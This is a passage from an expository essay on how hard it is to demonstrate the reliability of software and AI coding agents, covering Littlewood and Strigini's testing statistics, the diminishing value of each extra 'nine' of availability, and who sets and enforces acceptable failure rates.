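Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini agree in their 2011 article that engineers can now simulate far more testing. But they add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the oracle is right. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the oracle always accepts a particular serious mistake, even a billion passed tests can't rule that mistake out with more than 99.9% confidence.

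Their 1993 paper also calculates what a tester can conclude from a clean record alone. If a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 and only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Very high confidence therefore has to come mostly from other evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design.

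A good record on earlier projects helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the paper's formula gives the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. That is 92% after ten successes. After two, such as the rewrites by Bun and GitHub, it is 75%, which is too high if companies publish their failures less readily than their successes.

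An agent's reliability is harder to demonstrate than that of the code it writes, because the model behind the agent may change before the test is over, while a saved program stays the same. To show that an agent repairing live databases fails less than once in 1,000 repairs, its operators would need 3,000 repairs without a failure, which takes two months at 50 repairs a day.

### The cost of another nine

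Moving from 90% to 99% reliability removes nine out of ten failures. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) argues that this step is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that the step to 99.9% is just as hard again. Gorman, who trains software developers, suspects that agents have an economic "sweet spot" beyond which extra reliability costs more than it is worth, and that a person is still in the loop at that point.

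Gorman gives no measurements for agents, but older data on debugging support the general idea. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults as testing revealed them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

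Each further nine of availability is also worth less. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and every request has the same value. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability adds $900 in revenue. By the same calculation, the previous nine was worth $9,000 and the next would be worth $90. Yet Google warns that one improvement can cost 100 times as much as the one before.

Cheaper checking could change this, as Schleier-Smith predicts. In one small example from his talk, an agent built a game for about $2. Only about 15% of that paid for the text the model returned. The rest went to reasoning and to rereading its input as it tested its work, so agents can already do a lot of checking for little money.

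But each extra nine is worth only a tenth as much as the one before, so a tenfold drop in cost justifies only one more. Suppose each nine costs $5,000. A service that earns $1 million should then pay for 99.9% but not for 99.99%. If agents cut the cost of each nine to $500, 99.99% becomes worth paying for, but 99.999% still isn't.

Some errors won't become much easier to find. If 2% of changes are wrong and a quarter of those come from misread requests, tests based on the same misreading can't bring the error rate below 0.5%, however easy they are to run. Finding the remaining errors requires someone who knows what the request meant, which supports Gorman's guess about the person in the loop. Gorman's argument is weaker where a program can check the answer, as in Regehr's compiler tests.

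### Who sets the bar

The people who choose the acceptable failure rate often don't bear the whole loss. Suppose the failed payment change costs the shop $20,000 in refunds and staff time, and costs its customers $80,000 in bank charges and missed payments. The rule B > pL permits a failure rate of up to 1% if the shop counts only its own loss, but only up to 0.2% if it also counts its customers' losses.

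This is an old problem with software, but agents could make it bigger by producing more code. The blog post on recoverability compares AI-written code with spreadsheets, which are also full of mistakes. Spreadsheet errors mostly hurt the organization that made them, while software errors spread faster and further. The post leaves open who should be accountable when no person understands the code or the fixes.

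Contracts can make the provider share the loss. For a typical business product, Google might promise customers 99.9% availability, agree to penalties if it falls short, and set itself a stricter internal target. Customers without such a contract have less influence over the target. At Google, the managers responsible for a product usually set the target with the engineers who keep the service running.

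Regulators decide how reliable safety-critical systems must be, on behalf of people who have no say in how a company writes its code. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, society should decide openly whether to accept more risk, instead of asking engineers to claim more than their evidence supports.

A target also needs somebody who can enforce it. Google notes that error budgets work only if its reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. If agents release their own changes, someone has to be able to stop those releases too.
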